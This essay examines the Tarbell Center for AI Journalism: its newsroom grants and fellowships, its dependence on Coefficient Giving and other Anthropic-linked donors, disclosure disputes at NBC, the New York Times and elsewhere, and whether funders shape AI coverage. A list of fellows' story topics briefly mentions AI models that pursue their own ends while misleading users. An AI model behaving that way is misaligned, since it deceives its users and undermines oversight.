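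Tarbell supports reporting on more than extinction. The fundraising page *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists an MIT Technology Review project on AI's energy use, a FedScoop report on the US government's interest in Elon Musk's AI, and an investigation by the Greek outlet Solomon into an American AI company that had avoided fines across Europe. It also lists Time's articles on AI-designed pandemics and on the difficulty of testing AI for safety. An editor with no interest in effective altruism could have commissioned most of these stories.

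### Grants to newsrooms

In October 2026 Tarbell announced that it would give newsrooms and new media ventures at least $10 million by the end of 2027. Roush (2026) named the first two recipients in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*. *Machine Gods*, a twice-weekly video show that Kevin Roose and Casey Newton make in partnership with NPR, received $480,000. NPR's Power and Influence team received $250,000 to cover how AI affects politics and money. The two grants total $730,000, more than the $500,000 pilot that Tarbell had planned for 2026. Other newsrooms can apply until 11 December 2026.

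Most grants will be between $50,000 and $500,000, though a few could reach several million, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*. Tarbell's priorities include the leading AI companies, lobbying and campaign finance, AI incidents, jobs, China and AI's "transformative potential". Crosson said the larger fund would let the center support a wider range of perspectives.

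This is regranting, in which donors give money to Tarbell and Tarbell chooses who receives it. A newsroom grant gives Tarbell less control over the journalists than a placement does. Tarbell tests, interviews and trains its fellows, but NPR can use a grant to hire whomever it likes. Readers can also tell from a fellow's byline which articles the center paid for, while a grant to a team may support an editor or producer who works on everything the team publishes.

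The outlet also loses more when a grant ends than when a placement ends, since a placement provides only one temporary reporter whom the newsroom isn't paying. Without the grant, it may have to dismiss its own staff or find other money for their salaries, which gives managers a reason to stay on good terms with the funder. Tarbell promises that recipients will make all editorial decisions, and Roose told Semafor that the center had never interfered when Newton worked with it through his newsletter, Platformer. But Platformer had hosted a fellow, which is a much smaller commitment than a $480,000 grant for a new show.

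Regranting keeps the original donors away from the newsroom, because Coefficient Giving does not choose NPR as a grantee and NPR does not report to it. But it also makes the tie harder for the audience to see, since a listener who hears that Tarbell supports a show would have to look up Tarbell's donors.

### Where the money comes from

Most of the Tarbell Center's funding comes from Coefficient Giving. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in the AI safety grants database Trace, lists $25,993,457 for the center since 2022. Coefficient Giving gave $23.1 million of that, or 89%, in five grants. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, gave $2.11 million, or 8%, including $807,000 in September 2026. The EA Infrastructure Fund gave $593,334, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, gave $150,000.

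Two of the five Coefficient Giving grants date from when the funder was still called Open Philanthropy. The first was $999,000 in September 2023 for the fellowship and for Training for Good's general costs. Good Ventures' *Training for Good* lists it in the same community-building category as the first two Asterisk grants. The second was $2,888,000 in 2025. The other three must therefore total about $19.2 million. Most of that probably arrived after September 2025, when the center was still seeking $6.4 million for its 2026 expansion.

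The database is slightly inaccurate. Its total includes six gifts that Tarbell has since returned, and it omits seven donors that another directory, Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, lists among the center's funders, including the Casey & Family Foundation and the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation. Counting their gifts would lower Coefficient Giving's share somewhat, but they would have to be very large to lower it much.

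Abu-Fadel's article says that Tarbell had committed only about $400,000 over the previous four years, which looks much harder to reconcile with the other figures. That total cannot include the fellows' pay, since 16 stipends could cost twice as much in a single year. It seems low even for reporting grants alone, because Tarbell planned to award $350,000 of them in 2025. The new fund greatly increases the center's grants to others, but the center was already spending far more than $400,000 on journalism.

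If Coefficient Giving stopped paying, Tarbell could not continue at anything like its current size. All the other donors in Trace have together given about $2.9 million over five years. Twenty fellows on the lowest salary for 2027 would cost $1.5 million a year before Tarbell paid for any training, staff or grants. Transformer and any newsroom that had hired people with Tarbell's money would also be in trouble. Tallinn's gifts could keep a small fellowship going.

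### Rules for donors

Tarbell refuses anonymous donations above $10,000 and discloses the names of donors who give more than that. Crosson describes two editorial firewalls, one between donors and the center and another between the center and newsrooms. Tarbell asks partner newsrooms to disclose its support but lets them choose the wording and placement. In 2025 NBC News added a disclosure to a fellow's story only after OpenAI complained.

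The center has also returned money for reputational reasons. In September 2026 it sent $28,650 back to Manifund, a website where donors fund projects publicly, because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison. Ellison had run Sam Bankman-Fried's hedge fund and pleaded guilty to fraud after it collapsed. Tarbell said it would no longer raise money or advertise its own grants on Manifund.

The returned money was about 0.1% of the funding Trace records, and it came from six individuals who had nothing to do with the hiring. Returning it cost Tarbell little and spared it an association that was awkward for a funder of investigative reporting. Applying the same principles in a dispute with Coefficient Giving would cost Tarbell far more.

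### Results so far

By September 2025, Tarbell said it had supported more than 50 journalists, half of them through placements. It had an early target of 1,000 high-quality stories by 2029, which it later raised to 10,000 by 2030. These counts measure activity reasonably well, but some of the stories would have appeared anyway, perhaps assigned to a different reporter.

Tani thought fellows had produced "legitimately newsworthy scoops", some favorable to AI and others critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. He still advised editors to think twice about reporters paid by an organization with a point of view.

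Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety lab Apollo Research, had been a source for several fellows. He said they had read the research before calling, asked critical questions and made fewer factual errors than more experienced reporters. He added that he was not praising them for agreeing with him, and recommended a $10,000 donation. His account is useful because he could check the articles against his own work, but he may also have a stake in how fellows cover AI safety research, since it is his field.

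Another donor, Marcus Abramovitch, gave $7,500 even though he worried that Tarbell wanted to grow extremely fast and had not been very cost-effective. He admitted he had done few calculations on its cost-effectiveness. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and reviews nonprofits for donors, was unsure in November 2025 whether the field needed more investment or whether would-be reporters needed fellowships at all. He wrote that technology coverage was growing daily and that he never had trouble finding material. Still, he thought Tarbell was fairly unusual and would have been happy for it to receive a good deal more money, partly because a small sum could help a person get started. That argument has become weaker now that fellows' salaries reach $135,000.

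## Do the funders shape AI coverage?

Critics of donor-funded AI journalism say the donors influence what gets published. A funder could interfere directly by suggesting, changing or killing a story. It could also leave the editing alone but pay for the people and subjects it prefers. Reporters could censor themselves, avoiding stories that would upset a funder without being asked to. An outlet could also fail to disclose who paid, which doesn't change the article but leaves readers unable to judge whether the funding influenced it.

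### OpenAI's complaint to NBC

In October 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed nonprofits that had criticized it, including the Future of Life Institute, a Tarbell donor. The reporter was a Tarbell fellow. OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, not about the reporting, according to Tani, who broke the story of the dispute that December. NBC then quietly added a note about the connection.

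Crosson told Semafor that Tarbell never directs coverage, and called it "telling" that OpenAI was attacking the reporting instead of answering its findings. Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's communications director and a former executive editor of Time, said the funder was not involved in coverage decisions. She said it sees AI as a source of both enormous benefits and unprecedented risks, and called that view common sense. An unnamed executive at one of Tarbell's partner outlets thought OpenAI was looking for a conspiracy. OpenAI declined to comment.

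OpenAI was right about the disclosure. NBC should have told readers from the start that the institute was both a subject of the story and a donor to the organization paying the reporter. But the institute has given less than 1% of the money that Manifund records for Tarbell, so it had little power to pressure anyone, and nothing in Tani's account suggests that it tried.

The funding more plausibly affects which stories get reported. The Washington Examiner pointed out that NBC took on its Tarbell fellow only a month before announcing major layoffs. Without Tarbell's money, NBC might not have had a reporter free to work on the subpoenas. Even if the story exists because of that money, it can still be true and worth publishing.

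Tani sympathized with editors who accept free reporters, and compared the practice to other compromises publishers now make, such as taking a cut of sales on products they recommend. He still advised caution. He asked a leading thinker on ethics in nonprofit media for an opinion, but the person declined because of ties to one of the organizations involved.

### What other outlets told their readers

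In August 2026, Fox News reported that Time and The Verge were not disclosing who funded their AI fellows (Briceno 2026, *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters*). Tarbell lets newsrooms decide how to disclose its funding, so a line in a reporter's biography might meet its requirement even if almost no reader of the article sees it.

Most readers would learn very little from even a prominent mention of Tarbell. To see the tie that concerned Fox, they would also have to know that Coefficient Giving pays for most of Tarbell's work and gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, who invested in Anthropic. An editor could explain this in one sentence, and probably should in an article about Anthropic or OpenAI.

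The Examiner's first article, in 2025, described Tarbell's backers as donors skeptical of AI. Its September 2026 article, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), instead emphasized their links to Anthropic. "Allies" could mean people who own shares in Anthropic, the only ones who stand to make money, or people who merely agree with it about the dangers of AI.

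### The Anthropic shares

Some Anthropic shareholders help fund journalism about AI, and the financial argument is that this coverage could make them money. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and presents itself as the more cautious company, so stories about reckless AI development, particularly at OpenAI, could help it win customers, recruits and favorable laws.

Some funders of this journalism have also invested in Anthropic. When the company announced its first funding round in May 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and listed Moskovitz and James McClave among the others. Coefficient Giving and Tallinn have provided about 97% of Tarbell's recorded funding. McClave's BEMC Foundation helped fund Future Perfect, and in articles about Anthropic, Vox has disclosed his investment in the company.

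Politico made a similar argument about government in 2023. Its article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described how Open Philanthropy helped pay the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Politico warned that the network could push aside other worries about AI and benefit leading AI companies with ties to the network.

The donors' beliefs explain their behavior at least as well as profit does. Effective altruists worried about AI before Anthropic existed, and some of them later invested in the company, which said it shared their worry. They have also funded people whose proposals would badly hurt Anthropic's shareholders. The ban on superintelligence that Piper called for in The Argument would probably destroy much of the company's value.

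Moskovitz also intends to give his fortune away, so a rise in Anthropic's value could add more to his grants than to his personal wealth. Personal greed is therefore a poor explanation, but there is still a conflict of interest. People who run a foundation want more money to give away, and may find it easy to believe that an AI company they partly own is more responsible than its competitors.

If the argument is right, fellows should also go easier on Anthropic than on OpenAI. Tani wrote that their stories had criticized both companies, which is some evidence against a simple bias, though he gave no count. The Examiner's review of the 2025 fellows' articles did not compare coverage of the two. A fair test would compare fellows with staff reporters in the same newsrooms over the same months, allowing for how much news each company made. Without such a comparison, softer coverage of Anthropic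 is only suspected, though there is a plausible motive for it.

### Transformer and Jensen Huang

On 9 November 2026, *Jensen Huang should resign* (Hashim, 2026) called on the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia to step down. Huang had just admitted to an affair, widely thought to be with a woman who had until recently been a senior executive at Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer. The US government reportedly believed she was a Chinese spy. Hashim argued that Huang should go even if she was an ordinary civilian, because a relationship with a customer was a conflict of interest and Huang had told Bloomberg less than two weeks earlier that their dealings were "completely normal".

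Huang left three days later, as Reuters' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026) reported. The board reappointed him on 23 November, according to *Anthropic投资人被曝资助《纽约时报》专栏作者* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix). The article recounted a report by the US site ZeroHedge that connected Hashim's demand to Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, and through it to Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic. Nvidia had also opposed limits on chip exports to China, which Anthropic had supported.

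The timing proves very little. The New York Times, Bloomberg and the Financial Times had been reporting on Huang and Megaspeed for weeks, and Nvidia's share price had already fallen. Some management writers took a similar position. *What a tiny chorus of the 'Bring Back Jensen' tech bros* (George, 2026) defended Huang's exit on national security grounds, and *Why Jensen Huang Should Not Be Reinstated as Nvidia's CEO* (Sonnenfeld, Henriques and Tian, 2026) opposed his return. Both articles appeared after Huang resigned, so they don't show that Hashim was following a consensus, but a writer could reach Hashim's conclusion without a grant from Coefficient Giving.

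It is also hard to see how the crisis helped Anthropic. Hashim himself counted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among Huang's customers, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Patience (2026), in *No Leather Jacket Required*, noted that cloud companies that Nvidia had helped finance were finding it harder to raise money, and that Anthropic was setting its share price "in the middle of it all". An investor who wanted a high price would have been unlikely to choose that month for a scandal at Nvidia.

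Hashim's article had no note about Transformer's funders. No funder appeared in the article, so Transformer's written standards didn't require a note, but a funder can have an interest in a story without appearing in it.

### Jasmine Sun and the New York Times

ZeroHedge's report was mainly about Jasmine Sun, who writes an independent newsletter on AI. The Times hired her for its opinion section, as Editor & Publisher's *The New York Times announces new hires in Opinion* (2026) reported. According to 凤凰网, the Times announced the appointment on 17 November and published her essay on the beliefs of Anthropic's employees the next day. Anthropic priced its initial public offering that same day. The essay did not mention that she had received $50,000 earlier in the year from Omidyar Network, an Anthropic shareholder.

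Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organization of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, reportedly paid $1.5 million in March 2024 for Anthropic shares that the bankrupt FTX was selling, and the shares were worth more than $55 million when public trading began. ZeroHedge is a weak source for these figures, but Omidyar Network confirmed the residency by naming Sun in its own announcement. The program offered residents $8,000 a month for six months plus $2,000 for travel, and expected them to publish a story every month, according to its listing, *Reporters in Residence (Winter 2026)*.

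Sun had also received a grant from Tarbell, which some accounts confused with the residency. Crosson replied that Tarbell had not funded the Times essay. Its grant had paid for an article about data centers, published in August with a disclosure. Omidyar Network said its residents had full editorial independence, and its job advertisement had promised that the network would have "no editorial discretion" over their work. ZeroHedge published no response from the Times.

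No evidence has emerged that any investor interfered with Sun's essay. In *NYTimes*, an article on the conservative site Hot Air, Strom (2026) inaccurately called the money "Anthropic funding", although it came from one of Anthropic's shareholders, not the company.

The charge of missing disclosure is much stronger. According to its title, the essay drew on a year of conversations with Anthropic's employees, so Sun was probably talking to some of them while Omidyar Network was paying her. The essay also asked whether Anthropic would keep to its safety mission as a public company, and readers could reasonably want to know that one of the company's shareholders had recently supported the writer. The residency had ended by then, so Omidyar Network had less influence over her than a current funder would have had.

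The case is less relevant to effective altruism than the headlines implied. An effective altruism website advertised the residency, but people don't usually count Omidyar among the movement's donors. The program prioritized subjects such as market concentration and worker power, which are not among the movement's usual causes.

### What the money selects

No one has shown that a funder changed a story in any of these cases. Influence through selection is easier to demonstrate, since grantmakers have to choose whom to fund. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, said in response to the NBC dispute that Tarbell had already exercised its influence when it picked the fellows. A firewall between donors and articles doesn't prevent that kind of influence. Tarbell described its ideal applicant for 2025 as someone concerned about the risks of advanced AI, which supports his point.

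The resulting articles are better evidence of the size of the effect. The Examiner's informal content analysis found that AI safety and regulation were among the 2025 fellows' most frequent topics, but it didn't report how often they came up or check whether other technology reporters covered them less. The Examiner also cited studies showing that negative headlines attract more readers, which gives every newsroom a reason to publish negative stories about AI, regardless of who pays the reporter.

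Most of the subjects the Examiner listed have little to do with extinction. Fellows wrote about chatbots and eating disorders, data security, deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models and the energy use of data centers. The main exception was the tendency of some models to pursue their own ends while misleading users, a longstanding concern of AI safety researchers. A few stories were about benefits, including a report by the fellow at the South China Morning Post that AI had made a Chinese technology firm's research more efficient. A few days later, the same fellow covered a study on the mental health effects of flattering chatbots.

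That list fits poorly with some critics' claim that the donors are buying stories about the apocalypse. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* makes that accusation and cites Tarbell's placements to explain the press's gloom about AI. Sixteen fellows in a year could have influenced their own newsrooms, but they are too few to explain the tone of a whole industry's coverage.

Nathan Leamer, who runs the industry-backed group Build American AI, told the New York Post that a "huge ecosystem" was promoting AI doom without regard for the consequences. The Post supported this with a report from the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, which said a donor network centered on Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a commentary that quoted the Post article, called it deceptive. The Bull Moose report put donations to candidates, political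 groups and AI safety organizations at $611 million, about a tenth of the $5.9 billion. Coefficient Giving also spends heavily on causes such as global health, so the $5.9 billion is a poor measure of its spending on AI.

These complaints were part of a broader political fight. Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that by September 2026 the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism for promoting fears of AI doom. Critics said the administration was distracting people from growing public concern about AI.

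Other critics want more scrutiny of AI companies but think extinction is the wrong subject. The Pulitzer Center, which also makes reporting grants, has objected to grantmaking that spreads extinction narratives. These critics worry that such stories take space and money from coverage of harms people are already suffering. The Examiner's list is somewhat reassuring, because the fellows mostly covered those harms. It is weaker evidence about Transformer or Asterisk, whose editors choose their own subjects and have more reason to dwell on catastrophe.

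### Stories that reporters may avoid

Self-censorship is the hardest kind of influence to detect because it leaves no article to examine. Journalists have incentives to censor themselves. A fellow may want Tarbell to pay for a second year, a freelancer may want another reporting grant, and others may want a job at Coefficient Giving, which recently hired two senior journalists from Vox. Any of them could see, without being warned, that investigating Coefficient Giving could hurt their career.

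Most critical coverage of Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has come from outside the newsrooms it supports. Tani reported that a series of stories in Politico bothered Open Philanthropy, which brought in experienced political communications staff. Semafor, which published the NBC dispute, had ended its Tarbell placement after several weeks and so had little to lose. Future Perfect did report harshly on Bankman-Fried, but only after his money was gone. A tough investigation of Coefficient Giving by a current Tarbell fellow would be much better evidence that reporters feel free to criticize their funders.

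### Money from AI companies

AI companies pay for journalism too. Richard Tofel, a former president of ProPublica, put OpenAI's cash gifts to journalism at $25 million, slightly more than Coefficient Giving has given Tarbell. The recipients include the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute, which both support local news. Both grants were largely to help newsrooms use AI, so OpenAI was encouraging publishers to adopt its kind of product more than paying reporters to cover AI.

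Publishers earn much larger sums by letting AI companies use their articles. The Contrarian's *When the Newsroom Becomes a Server Farm* put Axel Springer's deal at roughly $13 million a year for three years, or about $39 million. That is more than all of Tarbell's recorded funding since 2022. The Atlantic, the Associated Press and Vox have signed similar deals, mostly on undisclosed terms. The Contrarian argued that the payments make it dangerous for newsrooms to criticize the companies they depend on.

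Licensing deals are sales, and publishers have good reasons to charge AI companies for their work. The companies also don't choose which reporters cover AI, so the selection effect is probably weaker than Tarbell's. But the conflict of interest is more direct, because reporters are supposed to investigate the companies paying their newsroom. Vox has received both kinds of money, with an early Anthropic investor supporting Future Perfect and OpenAI paying the publisher. Readers of a Vox article about either company need to know about both sources of funding.
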